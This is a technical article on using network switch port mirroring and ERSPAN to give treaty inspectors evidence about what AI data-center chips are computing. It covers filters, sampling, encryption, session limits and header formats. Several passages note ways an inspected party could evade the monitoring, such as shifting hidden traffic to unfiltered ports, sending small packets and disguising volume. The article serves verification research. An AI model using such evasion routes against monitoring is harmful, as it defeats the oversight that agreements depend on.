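# Switch port mirroring and ERSPAN as sources of treaty evidence in AI data centers

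## What a treaty inspector could learn from a switch

Port mirroring is a function of network switches that copies passing packets and sends the copies out of another port, where a monitoring machine can record them. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, calls it SPAN (Switch Port Analyzer), and the name has spread to other brands. A variant, ERSPAN, wraps each copy in an Internet Protocol (IP) packet so that it can travel across a network to a recorder elsewhere. Network staff use both mainly to trace faults and look for intruders. Port mirroring is quite ordinary. *A Framework for Detection and Classification of Attacks on Surveillance Cameras* (2025) describes a small lab that uses a Cisco switch with SPAN instead of a network tap to capture traffic from home cameras. Telecom companies also use port mirroring for lawful interception. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term,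 Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions an interception probe that connects through network taps or SPAN ports and runs at roughly 100 American providers.

AI clusters also depend on switches. A cluster is a set of AI chips, often many thousands, that work together on one job and must constantly exchange data to do it. If states agree to limit AI development, for example by capping the size of training runs or requiring reports of every new model, an inspector will want to know what those chips are doing. Examining copies of their traffic is a fairly direct way to find out, and the switches that could make the copies are already in the building.

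### The networks of an AI cluster

A large AI data center has several networks. The fastest one connects the chips inside a server or a rack. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, does this with NVLink, a proprietary link with its own switches (NVSwitch). NVLink runs mostly over copper, which is cheap but reaches only about three to five meters at these speeds.

Between racks, chips communicate over the compute fabric, the network of switches and links that joins a cluster's chips. Its switches are usually arranged in layers, with leaf switches connecting to the servers and spine switches connecting the leaf switches to each other. The longer links are optical fiber. NVIDIA sells two product lines for the fabric, Spectrum-X for Ethernet and Quantum for InfiniBand. A storage network connects the servers to the disks that hold training data and saved models. A general-purpose Ethernet network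 carries job scheduling, administrators' logins and users' prompts, and connects to the few fiber uplinks that leave the building. Engineers call traffic through those uplinks north-south, and traffic between machines inside the building east-west.

An inspector could learn very different things from each of a data center's networks, which Cankaya describes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026. The general-purpose Ethernet network shows what a job is meant to do, through scheduler commands, training scripts and prompts, as well as its results. Storage traffic shows which datasets the chips read and which models they load or save. The compute fabric carries the raw numbers of the computation, including activations (a model's intermediate results) and gradients (the corrections that training makes to a model's weights). A block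 of these numbers means little by itself, but it is nearly unique to one computation, so someone with access to the operator's records can check whether it belongs to a declared job. The inspector can learn all this only if the traffic is readable. According to Cankaya, most frontier AI computing still runs on unencrypted internal networks, though NVIDIA is moving toward encryption.

The volumes differ even more. Cankaya's example is a common building block of 32 servers with 256 chips. If it serves a chatbot at full load, it produces about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. At about 250 bytes per token, most of it packaging, that is less than 1 gigabit per second to the outside world. The links that join the same block to other blocks have a capacity of 204.8 terabits per second. This compares estimated traffic with capacity, but the factor of more than 200,000 is large enough that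 the volumes would still differ greatly if the links ran far below capacity.

A switch can copy only the traffic that passes through it, so its position matters too. Two chips in the same rack can exchange data over NVLink without sending any packets through a spine switch. Google's clusters are a more extreme case because one pod can contain more than 9,000 TPU chips. Cankaya points out that a whole frontier training run could finish inside such a pod without sending traffic between pods. Layouts also vary, with some operators keeping the storage and general-purpose networks physically separate and others running both through shared switches.

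### Switches and the traffic they carry

A switch is a box with many ports that forwards packets, which are short blocks of data with headers that give a destination and other information. A specialized chip, called the switch chip or ASIC, reads each packet's header, finds the outgoing port in a table and sends the packet on. An ordinary processor would be too slow for this, but the switch also has one to run the network operating system, the software that fills in the chip's tables and takes commands from administrators. To set up mirroring, an administrator gives a command to the network operating system, which writes a rule into the switch chip. The chip then makes the copies.

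Much of the traffic in a training cluster comes from all-reduce, an operation that adds up data from many chips and gives each chip the total. Groups of chips compute gradients on different portions of the training data, and all-reduce combines these gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. In the standard method, this happens at every training step, and the chips all send at about the same time.

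InfiniBand is a network technology with its own switches and adapters, long used in supercomputers. It supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory directly, with hardly any work for either machine's processors. RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) provides the same capability over Ethernet by carrying InfiniBand's transport messages inside Ethernet packets. Port mirroring was developed on Ethernet, so what an inspector can ask for depends partly on which of the two a data center uses.

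### What the inspector has to establish

In the literature on checking AI agreements, the prover is the party whose data center is inspected, and the verifier is the party or international body that checks whether the prover keeps the agreement. The host owns and runs the data center and its switches, and may be the prover itself or a company that acts for it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery, from cooperative verification, in which the prover helps to show that it complies. Mirroring is cooperative because the host must turn it on before the verifier can see any copied traffic, unless the verifier breaks into the switch.

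In a typical scheme, the prover declares what its chips have been doing, and the verifier looks for evidence that the declaration is true and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides this task into confirming that declared computing happened as claimed and met the rules, that known data centers did nothing else, and that no hidden data centers exist. Network evidence can help check a declaration's accuracy, but its more distinctive use is checking completeness, since a declaration can be accurate in every line and still omit the one job that breaks the agreement. A switch in a declared data center provides no evidence about undeclared ones.

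Cankaya's working paper assumes the worst case, in which the prover and verifier distrust each other and each is a government in league with all its companies. The verifier would like to steal the prover's models, code and training data. The paper also assumes that the prover wants to cheat without getting caught. This helps the verifier a good deal, because a single successful random check is enough to expose the cheating.

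Because of the risk of theft, the verifier in Cankaya's designs receives only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. Nobody can recover the original from a hash, but anyone who holds the original can recompute the hash and compare. The prover keeps the data and must produce it for a confidential check when the verifier challenges a particular hash. A mirror sends out whole packets, so the collector, the machine that receives and records the copies, would hold exactly what the prover wants to protect. A prover would probably insist that the collector stay inside the data center and release only hashes. ERSPAN's ability to send copies over long distances is therefore less useful under a treaty than inside a company.

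### Who has proposed network evidence

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on bandwidth or latency, and four include off-chip verification, which covers network measurements and other external sensors.

Baker and colleagues give switches the most explicit role. They judge it very difficult to tap individual chips at their connections to memory or to each other, because the data rates are in terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. They see better prospects for tapping at the level of the server or above, and name network switches, network interface cards and InfiniBand connections as places to do it. Data rates there are nearer 100 gigabytes per second, and the designs are more open and modular, but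 taps further from the chips capture less. Even 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the taps would have to sample at random or process data as it arrives.

Baker and colleagues sketch a protocol in which tamper-evident taps record random samples of everything that enters or leaves each chip or server, including kernels, the small programs that the chips execute. Computers that both sides have secured then rerun some of those kernels and compare the records with the code that the prover declared. Baker and colleagues call this comparison an unsolved problem, and it would remain one even if the packets came from a switch.

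In a research note, Cankaya considers replacing existing network equipment with modified equipment that also works as a tap. This could give the verifier firmer assurance that different kinds of traffic stay on separate paths. But Cankaya prefers separate taps on the cables, at least in the near term, because they disrupt the data center less. Copper links are harder to tap because an electrical signal can't be split the way light can. For these, Cankaya considers a "tapswitch", in which the vendor alters a switch chip such as NVSwitch to copy sampled traffic to a monitoring interface. This closely resembles port mirroring. It would add no delay to the live traffic, but it needs custom silicon and the vendor's cooperation, and Cankaya expects at least a year of lead time before manufacturing.

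In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping only a cluster's connections to the outside, reasoning that a secret job is of little use if its results cannot get out. Their gateway device hashes everything that enters or leaves and scrubs packet headers and timing, where a prover could hide messages. They acknowledge that the design does not directly stop a secret computation, and they regard taps on the inner networks as an additional layer of defense.

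*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes restricting traffic instead of reading it. Chips would sit in pods of about 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The paper's example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a full set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. In ordinary data-parallel training, each pod sends and receives one set per training step, or every 6.2 seconds, which takes about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. When the same pod answers users' questions, it needs only about 85 kilobytes per second for tokens, some 1.5 million times less. Methods that spread training over slow links shrink the gap. If pods exchange a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, training needs 13.1 megabytes per second, still about 150 times as much as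 answering questions. The paper suggests an illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second.

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports later experiments on AI chips, which support the basic claim that bandwidth limits separate training from answering prompts. If the two differ that much in the bandwidth they need, an inspector might tell them apart by the volume of mirrored traffic alone, without opening any packets. A prover who knew this could try to disguise the volume.

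### A mirror instead of a tap

None of these designs relies on the mirror function that the host's switches already have. The usual alternative to mirroring is a passive optical tap, a glass splitter that diverts a fixed share of the light in a fiber, typically 5 or 10 percent, to a monitor. The tap has no software or settings, it passes on whatever crosses the fiber, and both parties can check it under a microscope. But it takes light from the live link, and fast links have little to spare. It also does not work on copper, and every monitored fiber needs its own splitter. A mirror copies packets inside the switch, after the chip has turned the signal into bits to forward them. The copy therefore takes no light from the link, and mirroring works on both copper and fiber ports. But it depends on a rule in the switch's software and on spare capacity to carry the copies away.

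Mirroring is attractive mostly for practical reasons. It comes with the switch and needs no new optics on the live links, and an administrator can set it up remotely in minutes. Cankaya estimates that optical taps on the compute fabric would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent as much as the whole data center, and it is not yet clear that the fastest links would tolerate them. The working paper calls for verification hardware that states can deploy within weeks or months. On that timescale, mirroring may be the only source of evidence from many of the inner links.

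The value of such evidence depends on whether the switch copies every packet, whether every copy reaches the collector, whether the verifier can notice a gap, and who controls the switch. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) holds that network taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective, and there seems to be no reason to hold a mirror to a lower standard. Copies may be lost on the way to the collector because they compete for a port of limited speed and all-reduce traffic arrives in bursts. Even if the verifier notices a gap, a missing record does not show whether a fault or cheating caused it, and a prover who can plausibly blame a fault has less to fear from an inspection. The host's administrators can also change a mirror as easily as they set it up. Cankaya's working paper counts any information-processing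 chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it had it made and assembled at home. A switch chip in the prover's data center would rarely pass that test for the verifier.

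## How a switch copies packets, and how many ports it can copy

An administrator turns on port mirroring by defining a mirror session, a rule that specifies which traffic to copy and where to send the copies. The traffic usually comes from one or more source ports. The copies leave through an analyzer port, an ordinary port on the same switch that is cabled to the collector. An example in *SPAN and ERSPAN*, a chapter of NVIDIA's manual for the Cumulus Linux network operating system, uses four commands. Three set the direction, the source port and the destination, and the fourth applies those settings.

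### One packet through the chip

*Nexus 9000 Architecture* (Taifehesmatian, 2025) describes the inside of the switch chips that Cisco designs for data centers. Suppose a server sends a packet of gradients into port 1, the packet has to leave through port 9, and a mirror session copies everything that arrives on port 1 to port 2. The circuit behind port 1 turns the signal into a packet. A parser reads the headers and passes the relevant fields to a series of lookups, while the payload bypasses the lookups. One lookup finds the outgoing port from the destination address. Another compares the headers with a table of rules, including the rules for mirroring.

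The switch keeps this rule table in a small, special memory (TCAM) that checks a packet against every rule at once. On Cisco's newer chips with 400 Gb/s ports, each section of the chip holds about 6,000 rules for arriving traffic and 3,000 for departing traffic. Access control and traffic priorities use the same table, so an administrator who needs more room for mirror filters has to take it from another function and restart the switch. An inspector who asks for a long list of filters might therefore interrupt the job.

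The packet then crosses to the outgoing side of the chip, which makes the duplicate. When a packet has several recipients, Cisco's chips store it once and read it out several times, and mirroring probably works the same way. The original gets new headers for its next hop and joins the queue for port 9. The copy joins the queue for port 2, which sends it to the collector. SPAN traffic has its own class at that port, separate from the eight classes for ordinary traffic.

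Copies are most likely to be lost in the queue, which fills up if they arrive faster than the analyzer port can send them. This is called mirror oversubscription. NVIDIA's *Port Mirroring*, from the manual for Onyx, another of the company's network operating systems, describes two ways to handle it. By default, the switch discards the excess copies, and the live traffic continues without delay. The administrator can instead make the switch pause the senders until the analyzer port catches up. An inspector would prefer the pause, but NVIDIA warns that it might exhaust the switch's buffers and make it lose live packets, so a host that rents out its chips by the hour would be unlikely to agree.

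Even the default may not fully protect live traffic. NVIDIA warns in its Cumulus manual that an overloaded analyzer port can use up buffer space that ordinary packets need, and it advises caution whenever the combined speed of the source ports exceeds that of the destination port. The host therefore has a legitimate reason to limit mirroring.

### Copies on arrival and on departure

A mirroring session can copy packets as they arrive at a source port (ingress), as they leave it (egress), or both. Each packet that passes through a switch arrives once, so copying ingress traffic on all ports captures all the through traffic without duplicates. Copying egress traffic as well doubles the volume, but it might show what the switch did with each packet.

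On many switches, departure copies are poor evidence of what left the switch. With Cumulus Linux, the chip makes the departure copy from the packet as it arrived, before routing, so the copy still has its old hardware addresses and network tag. Extreme Networks' *Considerations for SLX 9150 and SLX 9250 Devices* describes a consequence of this kind of design. The chip may copy a packet for departure and later drop the original, which leaves the collector with a record of a packet that never left. Copies can also be missing for packets that did leave. IP Infusion's *Traffic Mirroring Configuration* gives an example in which ten frames each leave through two monitored ports, making twenty departures, but only ten copies reach the analyzer port.

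Arrival copies are easier to interpret. In a 2021 troubleshooting guide for Nexus 9000 switches, Cisco describes a server sending test packets through a switch and an engineer capturing them at the port where they arrive. The capture proves that the server sent the packets and that they got far enough into the chip to be copied, but not that the switch sent them on. Cisco lists three ways to check that, from most to least trustworthy: an arrival capture on the next device along the path, a diagnostic tool that reads out the chip's forwarding decision for a packet, and a departure capture on the original switch.

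An inspector who wants to follow data across a fabric should therefore ask for arrival copies on neighboring switches and compare them. Arrival copies at the next switch would also include packets created by the previous switch's own processor, which departure copies can miss. In Cisco's lab, a switch's processor sent a routing message out of a port every ten seconds, but a departure capture on that port recorded none in a full minute. Cisco documents this gap only for sessions that, like this one, deliver their copies to the switch's processor. In NVIDIA's Cumulus Linux, filter rules for departing traffic similarly apply only to packets passing through the switch, not to those it creates.

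### Filters, samples and truncated copies

Copying a whole port is the simplest kind of session and the most expensive. Vendors offer several ways to copy less.

A filter selects packets by their headers. Cumulus Linux can match the source or destination IP address, the protocol, the TCP or UDP port number, certain TCP flags and the switch port where the packet arrived. Arista, another large maker of data center switches, also offers filtered mirroring, which copies selected packets instead of everything that enters or leaves a source port. RoCE traffic uses a fixed UDP port number, so a filter can separate traffic between chips from an administrator's login on the same link. However, the prover's machines write the headers, so a prover who knows that the mirror copies only one port number can move hidden traffic to another. A filter that excludes known harmless traffic is therefore safer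 than one that includes only suspicious traffic.

A random sample is harder to evade. Many switches support sFlow, a standard under which the switch sends a collector the beginning of one packet in every N on average, along with traffic counters. At a rate of one in 10,000, with RoCE packets that each carry 4,096 bytes of data (the most RoCE allows), a 1-gigabyte transfer takes about 244,000 packets and leaves about 24 samples, so at least one packet is almost always sampled. A 1-megabyte message takes 244 packets and leaves no sample about 98 percent of the time. Sampling can therefore show that two groups of chips exchange a lot of data, but it cannot provide the complete record needed to check every packet.

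An inspector may also have to choose between sampling and mirroring. BugZero, a site that collects notices of known problems in vendors' products, quotes a rule from Cisco's Nexus 9000 documentation that no SPAN session can start while sFlow is set to sample even one port. A host that already uses sFlow for its own monitoring would have to stop sampling before mirroring could begin.

Truncation keeps every packet but shortens each copy. Cumulus Linux can cut copies to any length from 4 to 4,088 bytes in steps of four. Onyx cuts them to 64 bytes, which NVIDIA describes as enough for the Ethernet and IP headers. In a RoCE packet, the Ethernet, IP and UDP headers take 42 bytes and the basic transport header takes 12, so a 64-byte copy also includes the connection identifier and the packet's sequence number. It is too short for the full 16-byte header, found in the first packet of a memory write,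 that gives the memory address and the length of the data. Setting Cumulus Linux to 80 bytes would include that header too.

Truncating the copy of a full-sized RoCE packet to 64 bytes reduces the space it occupies on the link by a factor of about 50, from about 4,180 bytes to 84, including the mandatory gap between packets. But truncation removes the payload, which an inspector needs for the hashes in Cankaya's designs. From truncated copies, the inspector can learn who sent how much to whom and in what order, but can't get a fingerprint of the computation.

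Some switches can also copy only the packets they discard, a function called SPAN-on-drop. According to Cisco's white paper on it, *Nexus 9000*, most of the chips covered copy only packets dropped during forwarding, while the GX2 series also copies those dropped for lack of buffer space. The chip encapsulates the copy and sends it back through its own circuits using an internal port with a capacity of 200 Gb/s. An inspector could combine these copies with copies of arriving packets to identify which packets entered a switch but never left it.

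### What a copy leaves out or changes

Copies from an Onyx switch never include pause frames, which tell a neighbor to stop sending for a moment, because the circuit at the port handles them before the mirroring stage. Other control messages between switches do appear. RoCE networks commonly use pause frames to avoid losing packets, so the collector may record a sudden silence from a server without the pause frame that caused it. An inspector could mistake this silence for a break in the computation or for missing copies.

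Damaged frames are usually also missing from the mirrored traffic, because a switch normally checks each frame's checksum at the port and discards the frame if the check fails. This matters less, since the sender has to transmit the data again and the mirror can copy the good version.

A copy's headers may differ from those on the outgoing link. A switch that routes a packet replaces its hardware addresses and lowers a counter in the IP header, but a copy made on arrival has the original values. If the collector is not plugged directly into the analyzer port, Onyx can also add a network tag or a new Ethernet header so that the copy reaches it. This makes the copy longer, and the largest packets will lose their ends unless an administrator raises the analyzer port's maximum packet size. Hashes of whole packets would then not match, even if nobody had cheated. It seems safer to hash only the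 payload and to agree beforehand where it begins and ends.

Mirroring also loses exact timing. Two packets can arrive on different ports at the same time, but their copies must leave the analyzer port one after the other. With 1 megabyte of copies ahead of it, a copy waits 10 microseconds on an 800 Gb/s port. The collector therefore records when the copy left the queue, though some forms of ERSPAN add a time stamp at the switch. An error of a few microseconds hardly matters for measuring how long a training step takes, but it can make packets from different servers appear in the wrong order.

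### What encryption hides

Operators can encrypt data hop by hop or end to end, with very different results for a mirror.

Hop-by-hop encryption, usually MACsec on Ethernet, protects the data on each cable separately. The device at one end encrypts everything after the hardware addresses, and the device at the other end decrypts it. A switch has to decrypt an arriving packet before it can read the IP header and choose an outgoing port. Mirroring happens after that, so the copy should be in plain text. An optical tap on the same fiber would deliver the data still encrypted, so a mirror is better than a tap here if the inspector can trust the switch. Taifehesmatian lists MACsec mainly for Cisco's chips with 100 Gb/s ports, and also for one family of modules with faster ports.

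With end-to-end encryption, the sending server or its network card encrypts the data, and only the receiving end has the key. The switches in between cannot read the content, and neither can anyone who examines their copies. The network needs part of the header to deliver the packet, so that part stays readable. An inspector can therefore still get the addresses of the two machines, the size and approximate time of each packet, and the total volume. Some methods also encrypt the UDP header, which prevents filtering by UDP port number.

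Encrypted copies can still provide some evidence of content. An inspector could hash the encrypted payloads and later demand that the prover explain a particular one. The prover would then have to hand over the key for a confidential check, but encryption systems normally discard such keys soon after use. A treaty would therefore have to require the prover to keep the keys or to switch off encryption on the monitored parts of the network. This is less urgent today because, according to Cankaya, most frontier computing still runs on unencrypted internal networks, but NVIDIA's move toward encryption could make encryption the main obstacle to reading mirrored traffic.

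### Limits in the manuals

A switch can run only a few mirror sessions at once, because each needs its own resources in the chip. The table lists the limits NVIDIA and Cisco document for their Ethernet switches.

| Switches | Software | Sessions and analyzer ports | Source ports | Departure copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Spectrum-2 and later | Cumulus Linux | Session numbers 0 to 7; 4 destinations in atomic mode, 8 in non-atomic mode | No limit given | Made from the packet as it arrived; a bundle of ports needs a rule for each member |
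| NVIDIA Spectrum (first generation) | Cumulus Linux | 1 destination in atomic mode, 3 in non-atomic mode | No limit given | Same as above |
| NVIDIA Spectrum-2 | Onyx 3.10.4006 | 8 sessions, or 7 with buffer-drop monitoring | Explicitly unlimited | Allowed, and can go to a different session from arrivals |
| NVIDIA Spectrum (first generation) | Onyx 3.10.4006 | 3 sessions, or 2 with a recirculation port | Explicitly unlimited | Same as above |
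| Cisco Nexus 9300 | NX-OS 9.3(8) | 32 configurable, 4 active; 1 destination each | 48 per session | If three sessions copy both directions, the fourth can copy only arrivals |

In atomic mode, the switch loads a new set of rules next to the old one before changing over. This avoids a gap while the rules change, but it needs twice the space, which halves the number of destinations from eight to four. An inspector who wants continuous records might still prefer atomic mode.

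A switch may let an administrator configure many more mirroring sessions than it can run at once. Cisco allows 32 configured sessions, but only four can be active at a time. Extreme Networks' *General Considerations when configuring SPAN/RSPAN/ERSPAN* gives a maximum of 512 sessions per device. But the company's *Considerations for SLX 9150, SLX 9250, Extreme 8520, and Extreme 8720* lists only four hardware sessions for those models, two of which are reserved for other functions. That leaves two destinations for port mirroring, or one when a telemetry feature takes up the other.

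The host's own staff also use mirroring sessions. NVIDIA's tool for reporting dropped packets, What Just Happened, uses one destination when it monitors buffer drops. Cumulus Linux does not let one source send copies to two destinations, so the host's engineers and the inspector could not both mirror the same port to their own machines, but Arista supports several destinations in a single session. An agreement would have to reserve sessions for the inspector, and the host might fairly complain that it can no longer trace faults in its own network.

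Where a switch doesn't limit the number of source ports, the analyzer port's bandwidth limits how many copies it can send. According to NVIDIA's Onyx manual and a manual for the later release 3.10.4706, any number of sources can feed one session. An example in the Cumulus manual copies the packets arriving on ports 1 to 54 to a single analyzer port. The switch accepts such a command, but if all the ports ran at the same speed and the source ports were fully loaded, the analyzer port could send less than 2 percent of the copies.

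An analyzer port is no faster than any other port of its type. Extreme Networks gives the example of mirroring a 40 Gb/s port to a 10 Gb/s port, where the switch drops any mirrored traffic above 10 Gb/s. Some switches can instead send copies to their own processor, which saves a port and a separate collector but is far slower. On Nexus 9000 switches, Cisco limits these copies to 50 kilobits per second by default and advises against raising the limit without instructions from its support staff. At that rate the processor receives about three full-sized RoCE packets every two seconds, while an 800 Gb/s port can carry 24 million per second.

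Cisco's figures of four sessions and 48 sources come from a guide that it last revised in April 2023. Cisco describes them as values it has tested, which may rise in later releases. Large switches with several line cards can also run four sessions per card, as long as each session's source and destination are on the same card. Limits differ so much between models that an inspector needs the figures for the exact chip and software release, including for Arista's switches and for those that combine Broadcom's Tomahawk chips with SONiC, an open-source network operating system.

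### The cost of copying everything

The Cisco Nexus 9364E-SG2 is a typical large switch for AI clusters. It has 64 ports of 800 Gb/s each, or 51.2 Tb/s in total. Cisco introduced 800 Gb/s operation on this switch in NX-OS release 10.5(3)F. It lists SPAN, ERSPAN, SPAN-on-drop and sFlow among the switch's functions.

Suppose an inspector wants a copy of every arriving packet while the ports run at full load. Each monitored port receives 800 Gb/s, so its copies fill one analyzer port. The switch has 64 ports, so at most 32 can carry live traffic while the other 32 carry copies. This cuts its capacity for live traffic from 51.2 to 25.6 Tb/s. If the inspector also wants copies of every departing packet, each live port needs two analyzer ports, and at most 21 ports can carry live traffic.

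If mirroring leaves only half of each switch's ports usable, the maximum size of a two-layer network falls to a quarter. In such a network, each leaf switch usually connects half its ports to servers and the other half to spine switches. With 64-port switches, the network can have up to 64 leaf switches with 32 server connections each, or 2,048 in all. With 32 usable ports per switch, the maximum is 32 leaf switches with 16 connections each, or 512. An operator with more connections than that would need a third layer, which adds switches, optics and delay. Few hosts would accept this on a running cluster, and mirroring would lose its appeal as a cheap alternative to taps.

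If the ports carry only a fraction *u* of their capacity, the number of live ports can rise to 64 / (1 + *u*), which is 42 at half load and 53 at one-fifth load. But these figures are based on average loads, and all-reduce traffic comes in bursts that can fill a link completely for a short time.

The session limits may rule out the half-and-half arrangement anyway. Suppose the switch had the limits that Cisco documents for its older models, with four active sessions and one analyzer port for each. The four analyzer ports could carry 3.2 Tb/s and the other 60 ports can receive 48 Tb/s, so the mirror could copy at most 6.7 percent of the traffic at full load. An inspector could copy everything received on four ports and nothing from the other 56. Alternatively, each session could cover 15 ports, well under the limit of 48 sources, but the copies would be complete only if those ports received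 no more than about 53 Gb/s each on average. If the same 64-port switch had eight destinations, as a Spectrum-2 does, it would have 56 live ports and could copy at most 14.3 percent of their traffic at full load.

There may be a way around the session limit, because Cisco's guide allows a session's single destination to be a port channel, a bundle of several ports that acts as one. Four sessions with eight analyzer ports each would provide the 32 ports that full copying requires. But a switch usually chooses a port in the bundle for each packet by a calculation on the packet's headers. AI traffic consists of a few very large flows, so several could land on the same port and overload it while others stood idle.

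If all the packets are full-sized, a copy truncated to 64 bytes takes about one-fiftieth of the original's bandwidth, so two analyzer ports could carry the headers of everything that arrives on the other 62. The switch would lose 3 percent of its ports instead of half. Each analyzer port would then have to send about 740 million small packets per second, which some chips may not manage, and the collector would have to keep up with them. Truncation would save less bandwidth if the original packets were smaller, and a prover could choose to send small packets for that reason.

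## How ERSPAN carries copies to a remote collector

With plain port mirroring, the collector must be cabled to the analyzer port or at least be on the same local network. ERSPAN removes this restriction because ordinary routers can carry the wrapped copies. Even a collector in the same building can then serve switches in several halls.

ERSPAN never became a standard. *Cisco Systems' Encapsulated Remote Switch Port Analyzer (ERSPAN)*, by three Cisco engineers (Foschiano, Ghosh and Mehta, 2017), is its fullest public description. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards. According to the IETF's history of the draft, Foschiano uploaded the first version in October 2014 and the last on February 22, 2017. The draft expired that August while it was waiting for reviews, and an editor removed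 it from the queue in June 2018. Even if it had been approved, it would have been an informational document, not a standard. Switch makers implement the format in different ways, so a treaty that only required "ERSPAN" would leave many details unspecified. Negotiators would do better to list the fields they want in the treaty's technical annex.

### The wrapper, layer by layer

Suppose again that a switch copies a full-sized RoCE packet. Its Ethernet frame has 54 bytes of headers, 4,096 bytes of data, a 4-byte RoCE checksum and a 4-byte Ethernet checksum. The switch removes the Ethernet checksum and places new headers in front of the rest. A 14-byte Ethernet header directs the copy to the next router. A 20-byte IP header lists the switch as the sender and the collector as the destination. The next header is for GRE (Generic Routing Encapsulation), a general-purpose method for carrying one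 packet inside another. Finally, the switch appends a new Ethernet checksum, calculated over the whole wrapped packet.

The three types of ERSPAN differ in what follows the IP header. Type I has only a 4-byte GRE header, which indicates little more than that a mirrored frame follows. Type I encapsulation adds 38 bytes in total.

Type II lengthens the GRE header to 8 bytes to fit a 32-bit sequence number, which rises by one with each copy in a session. It also adds an 8-byte ERSPAN header, bringing the total to 50 bytes. The ERSPAN header has a 10-bit session number, which lets a collector sort copies from up to 1,024 sessions. A one-bit flag marks a copy that the switch has cut short. A 20-bit index identifies the port and the direction of the traffic, but each switch model assigns the values differently, so the collector needs that model's mapping to read them. Session numbers have to be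 unique only between one switch and one collector, so two switches can both use session 5. An inspector's record should therefore also keep the outer IP addresses.

Type III has a 12-byte ERSPAN header with a 32-bit timestamp, a bit for the direction and a code for damaged frames. An optional 8-byte extension has several layouts, some of which identify the source port or lengthen the timestamp to 64 bits.

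| | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes added to each copy | 38 | 50 | 54, or 62 with the extension |
| Overhead on a full-sized RoCE packet | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.3%, or 1.5% with the extension |
| Sequence number | None | 32 bits | 32 bits if the switch includes it |
| Session number | None | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Flag for shortened copies | None | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Timestamp | None | None | 32 bits, or 64 with some extensions |
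| Source port | None | In a 20-bit index | Only in some extensions |

The Type III sizes assume a GRE header with a sequence number, which Foschiano and colleagues include as an option in their general layout.

### What current switches produce

An inspector would want Type III, or at least Type II. Many of the switches in AI clusters seem to offer only Type I.

In NVIDIA's manual for Cumulus Linux on Spectrum switches, a wrapped copy consists of an Ethernet header, an IP header, a GRE header and the mirrored packet. It has no ERSPAN header, which matches Type I. According to the manual, Wireshark, a popular program for reading captured packets, may report an unknown ERSPAN version until the user changes a setting. That is consistent with Wireshark looking for an ERSPAN header and finding the start of the mirrored frame instead.

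Broadcom's Tomahawk chips are similarly limited, at least under IP Infusion's network operating system, OcNOS. IP Infusion's *Traffic Mirroring using ERSPAN* lists only Type I for Tomahawk, Tomahawk 2 and Tomahawk 4. Broadcom's Trident 3 and Trident 4 chips can also produce Type III, but the administrator has to select it because Type I is the default, and it works only for arriving traffic. That restriction matters little to an inspector, because copies of arriving traffic are more useful than copies of departing traffic.

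The evidence for SONiC is less direct. In a command reference from the switch maker Celestica, the settings for a mirror session include addresses, priority, GRE protocol value, queue and direction, but not an ERSPAN type or session number. An example from Dell Technologies for its own edition of SONiC uses the GRE protocol value 0x88BE, which Types I and II share. The lack of a session number setting suggests Type I rather than Type II.

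Other makers use GRE without following the draft closely. Arista sends remote copies through a GRE tunnel and can put its own metadata in the GRE header's key field, which ERSPAN always leaves out. Nokia's SR Linux can wrap copies using GRE protocol type 0x6558, and offers 0x88BE on only two models. A collector serving a mixed fabric would need a decoder for each format.

Cisco's own switches are the most likely source of Type II. According to an old Cisco manual for software release 6.x, Nexus 9300 switches support it. Cisco lists ERSPAN for the Nexus 9364E-SG2, its 64-port switch for AI clusters, but doesn't give the type. That model uses a different family of chips, so the older manual doesn't show which type it supports. An inspector could find out in a minute by capturing one copied packet and reading its GRE header. A value of 0x22EB means Type III, and 0x88BE with a sequence number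 means Type II.

If most of the fabric produces Type I, the collector receives copies with no sequence number, session ID or timestamp from the switch. It can still tell sessions apart if each one uses its own source address, which Cumulus Linux allows. But it has to timestamp the copies itself, and the wrapper has no sequence numbers to check for gaps.

### A full 400 Gb/s link

A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 billion bytes per second. A full-sized RoCE packet takes up 4,178 bytes, including the mandatory gap between packets, so a full link carries about 12 million of them per second.

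Each Type II copy takes up 4,228 bytes. Copying all the traffic from one full 400 Gb/s port takes about 405 Gb/s, so an analyzer port of equal speed overflows even if nothing else uses it. The analyzer port can send about 11.8 million copies per second and discards about 140,000, or one in 85. A plain mirror of the same port would just fit. On a 64-port switch at full load, an inspector could completely copy at most 31 ports with Type II, compared with 32 with plain mirroring.

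The overhead depends on packet size. The smallest Ethernet packets take up 84 bytes of the link, and their Type II copies take up 134, or 60 percent more. A prover who filled a link with such packets would make an equally fast analyzer port lose more than a third of the copies. The overhead also reduces the savings from truncation. Cutting a RoCE packet to 64 bytes reduces the bandwidth its copy needs by a factor of about 50 with a plain mirror, but only about 30 with Type II. Even so, the headers from a full 400 Gb/s link would need only about 13 Gb/s. OcNOS truncates only to 192 bytes, so copies from the same link would need about 24 Gb/s with Type I.

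A 32-bit sequence number has about 4.3 billion values, so at 12 million copies per second it returns to zero after about six minutes. At 800 Gb/s it takes three minutes, and a session that covers several busy ports takes even less time. With the smallest packets, a 400 Gb/s link uses all the values in seven seconds.

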